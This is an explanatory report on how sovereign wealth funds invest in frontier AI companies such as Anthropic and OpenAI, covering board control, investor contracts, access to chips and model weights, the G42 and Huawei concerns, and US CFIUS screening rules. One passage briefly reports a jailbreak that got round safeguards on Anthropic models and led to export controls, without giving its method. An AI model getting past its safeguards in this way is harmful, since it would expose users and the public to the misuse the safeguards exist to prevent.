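A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, but only the foundation appoints the board. Both figures match those from OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, so this year's funding rounds have probably reduced the stakes. Dilution does not affect the foundation's right to appoint directors. Its holding, including rights to more shares, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025,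 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

OpenAI enlarged its board to ten directors in July, and 金融界's *OpenAI再纳两名金融老将，IPO棋局渐明* (2026) lists them. The two newcomers are the heads of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank and the American bank BNY. None of the ten comes from MGX or another state fund, even though MGX co-led OpenAI's funding round in March.

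Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. When the company went public in June, he was its chief executive and chairman and controlled more than 82 percent of the votes, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). That left less than 18 percent for all other shareholders, so a state fund with 3 percent of those remaining votes would have about half a percent of the total.

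Norway's oil fund has tested how much influence a small shareholder has against Musk at Tesla, where he has far fewer votes. In November 2025 it announced that it would vote its stake of just over 1 percent against a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion, but shareholders approved the package with more than 75 percent of the votes cast.

### The contracts outsiders can't read

A fund with no useful votes might still gain influence through a contract. This was hard to rule out before Anthropic's listing. In early October, loops complained that the agreements governing the Trust and investors' rights were secret. Anthropic published many of its agreements three weeks later. Rijo counts 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement and the agreements for the Trust and the founders' company.

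Rijo notes that large parts of the commercial contracts are blacked out, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the price of Broadcom's chips. American rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. The company has to publish only its material contracts, so it might not disclose a private letter promising something to one small shareholder. These terms also matter for regulation, because American screening rules depend partly on whether a foreign investor has a board seat, a board observer or access to technical information.

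The contracts give suppliers far more power than a small shareholding does. Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover rent on chips, at 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Google could make up to $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. As Zinner says, the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Anthropic would worry more about losing access to billions of dollars in financing than about losing the goodwill of a shareholder with 1.5 percent of the vote. Rijo describes financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but none with a state fund.

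OpenAI's investor contracts are still private. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, and companies that do this normally have to publish their filing at least 15 days before they start presenting to investors. Since OpenAI doesn't expect to list before 2027, outsiders may have to wait months to learn whether MGX has information rights or a veto. Court cases sometimes reveal such terms sooner. Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 cap table* cites court disclosures from early 2025 indicating that Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic, with no voting rights, board seat or board observer.

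### Where state funds have taken seats

State funds sometimes take an active role in the companies they invest in. In June 2016, Saudi Arabia's PIF put $3.5 billion into Uber at a valuation of $62.5 billion, implying a 5.6 percent stake, and its governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined the board. The best-known fight over who should run Uber came a year later, when its founder, Travis Kalanick, resigned as chief executive after five large investors demanded it. Those investors were American venture and investment firms, and PIF was not among them.

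Uber's experience also suggests how a shareholder might affect what a company says. In 2019 Axios asked Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the Saudi government's murder of Jamal Khashoggi. He called the killing a serious mistake and compared it with Uber's mistakes with self-driving cars, one of which had killed a woman. He soon withdrew the remark and apologised. Having the head of the Saudi fund on his board may have made him cautious, or he may have just answered badly.

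When TikTok's American business separated from its Chinese owner in January 2026, MGX, Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake each took 15 percent. An MGX executive, David Scott, became one of its seven directors. The venture is responsible for protecting American users' data, securing the recommendation algorithm and moderating content. Scott has one vote on a mostly American board, so he can't decide any of this alone, but he can take part in discussions that a passive shareholder wouldn't hear.

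The table below compares what investors own with what they control. It also includes the Trust and the founders' Class F share, which have no claim on Anthropic's profits.

| Holder | Company | Economic stake | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | None | Elects 4 of 7 directors |
| Founders' Class F share | Anthropic | None | Decides the other 3 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6 percent | None |
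| Google | Anthropic | 13.4 percent | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | 26 percent before this year's rounds | Appoints the board |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27 percent before this year's rounds | None |
| MGX | TikTok's US business | 15 percent | 1 of 7 directors |
| PIF | Uber, in 2016 | About 5.6 percent | 1 director |

In 2012 Qatar's sovereign wealth fund used a minority stake to improve the terms of a large takeover. The commodity trader Glencore owned about 34 percent of the mining company Xstrata and wanted to buy the rest. Glencore could not vote its Xstrata shares and needed the support of 75 percent of the others, so holders of about 16.5 percent of Xstrata could block the deal. Qatar's fund had built up about 12 percent and demanded a higher price. Glencore raised its offer from 2.8 Glencore shares for each Xstrata share to 3.05, an increase of 9 percent.

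Qatar wanted more money, as any investor would have, so the case isn't evidence of a political motive. It shows why the voting rule matters as much as the size of the stake. Qatar's 12 percent was nearly a veto at Xstrata, but the same percentage of Anthropic's Class A shares would give it 6 percent of the vote, and the founders would always win.

### What the finance research found

Economists have studied sovereign funds as shareholders since the late 2000s, mostly in listed companies. Much of their evidence comes from measuring how far a company's share price moves relative to the wider market around the day a fund's purchase becomes public. This movement indicates whether other investors expect the new shareholder to help or harm the company.

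The best-known result comes from *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, 2015), which compared 1,018 purchases by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. Share prices rose by about 0.9 percent over three days when a sovereign fund bought, against about 5 percent when a private investor did. Over the following three years, the companies that sovereign funds had invested in also had weaker growth in sales and in return on assets. The discount was larger when a fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. The paper concluded that political influence reduces a company's value.

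But a discount could also come from a fund doing too little. A private investor with a large stake often pushes managers to perform better, and share buyers pay for that expectation. A foreign government's fund may keep quiet for fear of a political backlash. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson favoured this explanation in *Quiet Leviathans*, an earlier version of the work that they wrote with William Miracky in 2010. The later finding about board seats points towards interference, because a fund that takes a seat is presumably not trying to keep quiet. Still, funds may ask for seats at companies that are already in trouble, and statistical controls can't fully correct for this.

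Other studies found milder effects. Jason Kotter and Ugur Lel's *Friends or Foes?* (2011) examined 417 purchases and found that share prices rose by about 2 percent at the announcement, with no substantial long-run effect on the companies' performance or governance. It concluded that sovereign funds resemble passive institutional investors. *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2010), by Kathryn Dewenter, Xi Han and Paul Malatesta, found a rise of about 1.5 percent across 227 purchases. It also found that slightly more than half of the companies later had at least one event suggesting that the fund was monitoring or influencing them. The funds may not have caused these events, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that sovereign funds are nearly always passive.

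In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar studied 2,662 direct private equity investments that 29 funds made from 1984 to 2007. Funds whose management involved politicians were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used external managers. They also tended to buy into industries with high share prices relative to earnings, and those valuations tended to fall over the next year.

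MGX fits only part of that pattern. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, but its largest AI investments are abroad. It has certainly bought into an industry with high valuations, so the study gives more reason to worry about MGX's returns than about its influence over Anthropic. The three economists measured where funds invested and how prices then moved, but did not examine whether politicians gave orders to the companies the funds invested in.

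None of these samples includes a frontier AI company, and most of the purchases were in companies with nothing like Anthropic's Class F share, so the studies are useful mainly as a guide to what to look for. If Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson are right, a state fund with a board seat is more worrying than one with a somewhat larger holding and no seat. No state fund is known to have a board seat at Anthropic or OpenAI.

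### What investors have done at AI companies

Investors in AI companies have sometimes had influence without votes. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors ran a nonprofit, and investors could not remove them. Yet four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to accept. The staff also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion.

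No state fund had publicly invested in OpenAI at that point, so the episode is not direct evidence of how one would behave. But MGX has since bought shares from OpenAI's staff. Employees who hope to sell more may care what MGX thinks, which would give it some of the leverage Thrive had in 2023.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test, because state funds were already shareholders when it began. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune then spoke to six Anthropic investors and found them divided (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic’s investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight*). J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's position but thought it had to be realistic about adversaries with fewer constraints.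 Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Anthropic had done the right thing, even if it lost money as a result.

None of the three works for a state fund, and six people are a small part of Anthropic's investors. Still, the interviews suggest that shareholders were not all pushing the company in the same direction. Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked memo and said he still hoped for a settlement, but Anthropic kept litigating. In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

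MGX had a reason to want a quick settlement, since Abu Dhabi depends on the same American government for its advanced chips. It is not publicly known whether MGX told Amodei this. The dispute did not stop MGX or GIC from investing in Anthropic again in May, less than three months after the designation.

MGX may have influenced OpenAI's plans in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, seven months after MGX first invested, OpenAI announced that it would help build a large data centre there with G42, MGX's founding partner. The investment may have helped G42 get the deal, but Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco joined the same project, the White House supported it, and Abu Dhabi could offer cheap energy and capital, both of which OpenAI lacked. Showing that MGX's stake made the difference would require evidence that OpenAI had preferred to build elsewhere, or not at all, until MGX asked.

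None of these episodes documents a state investor changing a frontier AI company's decision. This is fairly good evidence that the funds have not openly fought the companies they own shares in, but much weaker evidence about private requests, which would leave no voting record and which both the fund and the company would have good reason to keep quiet.

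## Whether investment gives a foreign government access to technology

A state fund without enough votes to control a company may still learn things its government would like to know. Shares alone give the fund some financial information but very little technology. Gulf states have obtained AI chips and data centres through separate contracts and American export decisions, although their willingness to invest helped them get both.

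### What a shareholder can see

Investors in a private funding round often learn the most before they buy. The company shows them its accounts, forecasts and spending plans under a confidentiality agreement, and some then decide not to invest. Those that invest may get information rights, which entitle them to regular updates. A listed company has to publish its results, so a government can read them without owning a share.

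Research plans are harder to obtain. Directors and board observers see them, but ordinary shareholders usually hear only general descriptions of what the company hopes to build. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect some company records. Since 2025 these records have mostly been formal documents such as minutes, board papers and annual accounts, and the company can black out anything unrelated to the shareholder's purpose.

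Ordinary shareholder rights don't cover technical secrets such as source code and training methods. If a company shared them with a foreign fund, US export law might apply, because disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even within the United States.

A model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, are the most valuable thing a company could lose. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer. Owning shares in the company gives an investor no right to a copy. Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models, which run until 2032, come from a licence the two companies negotiated, not from its shares. The main protection for the weights is the company's own interest in keeping them, and the legal barrier to handing them over is lower than one might expect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced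 AI Models* (2026) notes that a January 2025 rule extended export controls to weights, but that the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it.

Companies choose who may use a model before its general release. When Anthropic first let outsiders use its Mythos model in April 2026, the partners it named included four of its shareholders (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) but no state fund. Those four also make much of the software and hardware that Mythos was meant to help secure, so their shareholdings probably had little influence on Anthropic's choice.

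An AI company's shareholders have no claim on its chips either. A government that wants its own chips has to buy them from a manufacturer such as Nvidia, with American permission where export rules require it. It could also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and Congress was considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access.

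### Investments tied to data centres

A government can seek more than a shareholder gets by combining its investment with a data centre contract. The table compares the main deals of this kind with the state investments in Anthropic, which have no known contract attached.

| Investor and AI company | Paid for shares | Linked data centre | Who builds or owns it | Security terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
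| MGX and OpenAI, United States | Unknown | Stargate, announced as a $500 billion plan; MGX's part reportedly about $7 billion | SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were the first equity partners | None specific to MGX |
| MGX and OpenAI, UAE | Same shareholding | Stargate UAE: 1 gigawatt within a planned 5-gigawatt campus | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | Export rules; the full agreement between the governments is unpublished |
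| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | $3 billion | 500 megawatts | Humain with xAI; ownership split unpublished | Chip exports subject to security and reporting conditions |
| MGX and Mistral, France | No known shareholding | Campus AI: up to 3 gigawatts | MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral; ownership split unpublished | None known |
| GIC, QIA, Temasek and MGX, with Anthropic | Unknown | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable |

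The location of a data centre matters more than who owns it. MGX can earn rent from a building in Texas, but it can't ship the chips inside to Abu Dhabi without complying with American export rules. In France, Mistral has priority in using the computing capacity, and Abu Dhabi will get none of it unless it rents some.

The Abu Dhabi campus is different because the hardware will sit in the investor's own country. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a G42-led consortium working with American partners. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts should start operating before the end of the year.

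If OpenAI serves customers from this campus, it will have to put copies of its model weights on servers there. Emirati authorities would then have physical access to the weights within reach, which owning shares in OpenAI could not give them. Encryption and American operators would make theft difficult, but a host government controls the police, the power supply and the roads.

The UAE may also spread the campus's servers across more sites, which would protect them from missiles but leave more buildings to guard against theft. After Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE began redesigning it as a network of smaller sites around the country, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. The options included underground halls and, for the most sensitive military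 workloads, sites inside mountains, so at least some of the computing seems to be meant for military users.

Humain agreed to the data centre deal before it invested in xAI, so it did not get the deal by being a shareholder, though the two may have been a package. Humain also needed American permission for its chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to Humain and G42. G42's limit was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that a preliminary agreement had set aside for it, based on figures in the Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE*.

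Neither GIC nor MGX, both state-backed investors in Anthropic, is known to have received a data centre, a licence to the models or computing capacity in return for its investment. This fits what Amodei told his staff about taking Gulf investment but keeping data centres out of the Gulf.

### What the UAE got from Washington

The American government has linked chips to investment more openly than any AI company has. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on July 10, lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, have the same privilege until April 6, 2027. To keep it after that, they must become American companies or apply for approval. MGX still needs licences, but the department said it intended to review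 applications involving MGX "favorably".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, announced the change together with a renewed Emirati promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Investing therefore helped the UAE obtain hardware, but through a bargain between governments. MGX's Anthropic shares would not obviously count towards that promise, which covers infrastructure.

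Investment was only one of the reasons the department gave. It also credited the UAE with helping the United States in the war with Iran. The department put Emirati investment in America at more than $1 trillion, which presumably includes pledges, since it is nearly twice the UAE's annual economic output.

The rule also allows eight American companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to receive chips in the UAE without a licence. Anthropic is not one of them, even though MGX's stake in it is worth more than $20 billion. Approval seems more closely tied to plans to build in the UAE than to MGX's shareholdings, though the administration's quarrel with Anthropic could also explain the omission.

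### G42, Huawei and Microsoft

The main worry about sending AI technology to Abu Dhabi is that it could end up in China. According to the Middle East Institute, G42 had partnerships with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and with the genetics company BGI, and invested in Chinese businesses. The most serious allegation is that technology from G42 reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. American intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Middle East Eye. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the intelligence behind it is still secret.

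In December 2023 G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Fortune (2023) reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times*, "We cannot work with both sides." G42 later said it had also sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

The sale reduced G42's own ties to China, but the wider business group of its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, kept some of them. Senate Banking Democrats cite a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm in that group, had taken over G42's China fund.

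Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after these promises. According to The Jerusalem Post, the companies drew up a binding security framework in consultation with both governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. If G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts. Smith told Reuters that a later phase might involve moving model weights to the UAE, which would need American approval.

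As a minority shareholder in G42, Microsoft got a board seat and a say over G42's suppliers because G42 badly wanted American technology. MGX has no comparable leverage over Anthropic.

Outsiders can't check how well G42 has kept its promises, because the companies have published neither the full agreement nor an independent audit. No public finding shows that G42 has broken them. The missile allegation dates from before the promises, so it is relevant to G42's trustworthiness but not to its compliance.

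American officials, who have more information, have disagreed about how well the UAE protects sensitive technology. In its July 2026 rule, the Commerce Department called the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and noted that the department keeps an export control officer there. But Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in an August letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that the department's staff had reportedly warned that the technology could be diverted to China. She also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the United States had intercepted communications showing that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. Warren was relying on press reports, and the intercepts as described don't show that any theft took place. Her point about the UAE's status is easier to check. The UAE belongs to none of the four international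 export control groups, while every other country with the same trade privileges belongs to at least one.

The promises also cover too few companies. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged American officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to separate other technology companies from China. Lunate's purchase of the China fund gives them reason to ask.

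### The argument that American suppliers reduce the risk

Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called Microsoft's investment in G42 a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024). The reasoning is that a company running on American chips and software needs regular replacements and upgrades, and would lose them if it passed technology to China. Washington couldn't make that threat if it had refused to sell at all.

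G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is the best evidence that threatening to withhold chips works. The Senate Democrats' *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are the ‘Art Of The Steal’* objected that the larger chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE would give China a chance to steal the technology. Both can be true, because the threat loses its force once all the chips have been delivered.

This makes the July rule hard to defend on Chhabra's grounds. When each shipment needed a licence, American officials could regularly review how G42 had behaved since the last one. G42's exemption at least has an end date, but the one for Emirati government agencies does not, so Washington would have to revoke it, which is harder than declining to renew it.

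### Shares in competing developers

Varghese reports that MGX's board reviewed its Anthropic and SpaceX investments in October, and that directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The same people were thus considering the results of competing companies at one meeting. They didn't necessarily have private figures, since the press had already reported much about both companies' revenue.

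An investor with shares in competing developers could pass information between them without copying any files. For example, an MGX executive who learned that OpenAI was about to buy far more computing capacity than expected could tell Anthropic, or just advise it to sign its own contracts sooner. American venture firms with shares in several developers create the same problem, but MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs a national AI company and a fund with shares in the Chinese developer MiniMax.

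Abu Dhabi has a strong financial reason not to help MiniMax at Anthropic's expense. MiniMax raised only about $620 million from all buyers in its listing, a small fraction of what MGX's Anthropic stake is worth. Abu Dhabi would be more tempted to help G42, because G42 develops its own models and its success is a national goal.

Altman said under oath, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that investors with access to the company's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. It is not publicly known whether MGX had such access, or whether OpenAI would count MGX's Anthropic shares as passive.

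### The June 2026 order and the Pentagon case

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that, to comply, it was disabling both models for all customers.

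Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which someone had shown to the government. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites press reports that researchers at Amazon had found it. Reuters obtained Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Amodei. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

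Mayer Brown describes two legal grounds for the order: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither concerns who owns the company. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It could therefore refer to shareholders in passing, but no published account mentions such a reference.

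On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. The organisations that regained access were American and run or defend critical infrastructure. Being a shareholder is not known to have helped anyone get an exemption. The department relaxed its controls four days later, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

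If the reports about Amazon are right, the investor that affected access to Anthropic's technology was an American company. Its researchers reportedly found the flaw by testing Fable after its release, which other customers could also have done, so Amazon didn't need to be a shareholder to find it.

The Pentagon's case is not known to have involved foreign shareholders either. When an appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's own ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

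An administration looking for reasons to call Anthropic a security risk could have cited Abu Dhabi's stake in the company, but apparently didn't. This is only weak evidence that officials thought the stake harmless, because the administration was also seeking Emirati investment at the time.

### Leaks on the public record

There is no published case of a government obtaining technology through its shares in a frontier AI company. The allegations about G42 and Huawei concern a business relationship, and the intercepted communications that Warren cites concern what China hoped to get from such a relationship.

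The documented cases of AI technology reaching Chinese companies involve employees and customers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while he was secretly working with companies in China. The next month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority had invested in MiniMax a month earlier, but collecting Claude's answers would have required only the accounts.

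There is no known case of a leak through a shareholder, but this is stronger evidence that model weights have stayed secret than that company plans have. Weights are very large files on closely watched servers, so a company has a fair chance of noticing if someone copies them. If a fund manager repeats what a chief executive said over dinner, there is no record for the company to find.

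## How governments screen foreign state investment in AI companies

American officials can review a foreign investment if it might give the investor control of an American company, access to its technical secrets or a role in its key decisions. As far as outsiders can tell, the stakes that state funds hold in Anthropic and OpenAI give them none of these. If so, the funds did not need official approval, even to invest billions of dollars.

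The United States reviews these investments through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs and whose other members include the departments of Defense, State, Justice and Commerce. According to its annual report for 2025, CFIUS may consider only a deal's effect on national security. It therefore can't reject a fund's investment solely because the fund's government jails its critics.

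### Control

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. The federal regulation *Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor uses it. The definition sets no minimum stake. A foreign company that buys 9 percent of a business has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives, and one with 7 percent has control if it can terminate the business's significant contracts. But a foreign company with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only the standard protections for minority shareholders does not have control. MGX's 15 percent stake and one of seven board seats at TikTok's US business look much like this last case.

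A government can't easily avoid the rule by dividing a purchase among its funds. CFIUS considers whether several foreign shareholders belong to the same state, so it could look at MGX, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority together.

The control rules exempt a purchase of 10 percent or less of the votes if the investor's only purpose is passive investment. The investor can keep ordinary voting rights. It loses the exemption if it negotiates the right to appoint a director, according to an example in the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces. The America First Investment Policy defines a passive stake more strictly, as one that carries no voting rights either.

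### Investments without control

Until 2018, a foreign investor that stayed clear of control was outside CFIUS's reach. Congress then extended the committee's powers to some smaller stakes, and the Treasury set out the details in the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). The regulations call such a stake a covered investment. The company must develop critical technology, run certain critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data about Americans, and the investor must also get at least one of the rights listed in FindLaw's *Covered investment*:

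- access to important technical information that isn't public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone for either;
- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares.

CFIUS can review a stake as small as a tenth of a percent if it comes with one of these rights, but a much larger stake without any of them can fall outside its authority. Two percent of Anthropic cost about $30 billion at the November offer price, and CFIUS could not have reviewed a fund's purchase of that stake on the stock exchange.

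Financial information doesn't count as technical information. A fund could therefore receive an AI company's private budget without making a covered investment.

A large AI developer probably meets the company half of the test because of the health data its users share. The regulations count identifiable health data as sensitive if a company holds it on more than a million people, and people tell chatbots a great deal about their health. This would bring the developer within the rules even if its models didn't count as critical technology.

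The rules are looser for state money invested through an American venture firm. Under eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign investor in such a firm's fund can sit on the fund's advisory board without making a covered investment, if an American manager makes the decisions and the investor gets no control or technical information. Saudi money that reaches an AI company through Andreessen Horowitz would therefore normally fall outside the rules. When a fund's deal does come before CFIUS, the committee can still find out whose money is involved. The law firm Covington (2023) reported that CFIUS had confirmed that it asks for the names of all of a fund's foreign investors, even if the manager has promised to keep them private.

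### Who has to file

Most filings are voluntary, but eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* sets out two cases in which the parties must file at least 30 days before closing.

One rule specific to foreign governments applies when an investor gets at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive American business and a single foreign government has at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. For an investment fund, eCFR's *Substantial interest* counts only the government's share of the fund's manager. MGX can therefore take in any amount of outside money and still count as a government investor, as long as Abu Dhabi owns the manager.

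No state fund comes near 25 percent of the votes at a leading American AI company. At Anthropic, where all the Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, a fund would need just over half of those shares to reach 25 percent, which would have cost roughly $500 billion at the offer price. The one filing rule written for state investors therefore has no practical effect on how they buy into AI.

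The other rule covers critical technology. If the company develops technology it would need a licence to export to the investor's home country, the parties must file for any covered investment, whatever its size. Investors who break either rule can be fined up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

### A 2 percent stake, with and without an observer

If an Abu Dhabi state fund buys 2 percent of an American AI developer with millions of users and gets only ordinary voting shares, CFIUS can't review the deal, even if every member of the committee distrusts the buyer. The fund can't decide anything important by itself, so it doesn't have control. It also has no board seat, no technical information and no say beyond its votes, so it hasn't made a covered investment.

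If the developer lets the fund send an observer to board meetings, the same 2 percent stake at the same price becomes a covered investment, and CFIUS can impose conditions on it or ask the president to block it. The fund must file with CFIUS only if the developer has critical technology that would need a licence for export to the UAE. Otherwise, it could close the deal without telling the committee and risk a review later.

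| What comes with the 2 percent | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | No | No |
| Votes and the private budget | Probably not | No |
| An observer's seat | Yes | Only if the critical technology rule applies |
| No votes, but access to training methods | Yes | Only if the critical technology rule applies |
| A veto over dismissing the chief executive | Yes, because it gives control | Only if the critical technology rule applies |

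The regulations contain a similar example, in which a foreign company buys a 4 percent stake with an observer's seat and doesn't have to file. The example's conclusion about filing is out of date because it relies on an industry test that the Treasury dropped in 2020.

The fund couldn't avoid a compulsory filing by taking the shares first and the observer's seat later. In 2023, CFIUS published guidance that the filing deadline for a deal with several stages is based on the date the investor first receives any shares. Covington warned that this could complicate venture deals, where investors often provide money quickly and settle their rights afterwards.

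### Whether a frontier model is critical technology

eCFR's *Critical technologies* takes its definition almost entirely from other laws, mostly export controls. The definition covers weapons, nuclear equipment, some dangerous pathogens, many items on the Commerce Department's control list, and "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An AI model qualifies only if some export control applies to it, however powerful or dangerous the model is.

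Even before 2026, it was unclear how CFIUS's regulations applied to model weights, because the Trump administration doesn't enforce the January 2025 export controls on them. Under the regulations, companies must ignore most licence exceptions when they work out whether an export would need permission. The regulations don't cover a control that officials have not repealed but have promised not to enforce.

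The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 briefly strengthened the case. One of the legal grounds Mayer Brown describes, the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, comes from the same section of the 2018 act that CFIUS's definition of critical technologies refers to. On a plain reading, the two models became critical technologies on June 12, and a foreign fund that agreed to take an observer seat at Anthropic the next day would have had to file.

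There is a reasonable argument against this reading. The section, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, describes a regular process in which several departments identify the technologies together. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic restrictions had not gone through such a review and had not needed to. If a technology must go through the process to count as critical, Commerce imposed a licence requirement without creating a critical technology. Neither Commerce nor CFIUS is known to have said which reading is right.

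The question became much less urgent when Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models on June 30, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. A technology's status normally depends on when the parties sign a binding agreement. Anthropic announced its big funding round in May and listed in November, so the 18 days of controls probably changed nothing for its state shareholders. But Commerce could reimpose them with one letter, and a fund negotiating for a board seat would have to allow for that.

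These companies also develop technology other than models. SpaceX builds rockets, which are on the munitions list, so a Gulf fund that got its SpaceX shares through xAI would almost certainly have to file before taking an observer's seat. OpenAI has been designing its own AI chips with Broadcom, and chips of that kind are on Commerce's control list. For both companies, whether a fund must file may be fairly clear, for reasons that have little to do with models.

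### What CFIUS can do with a deal

Parties can file either a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 more days. If a foreign government would control the business, CFIUS investigates unless it decides that the deal won't harm national security. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advises investors with complicated ownership or sensitive technology to consider filing a full notice from the start, since CFIUS may respond to a declaration by asking for a notice anyway.

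Most deals go through. CFIUS clears a deal when it has no unresolved concerns, and it can't normally reopen the case unless someone gave it false information or broke a condition. If it has concerns, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, which sets binding conditions for the investment to go ahead. In 2025 these conditions included keeping technical information from the investor, restricting its communications with the company, and requiring it to get the government's approval before increasing its stake. If no conditions would resolve its concerns, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it or order a sale.

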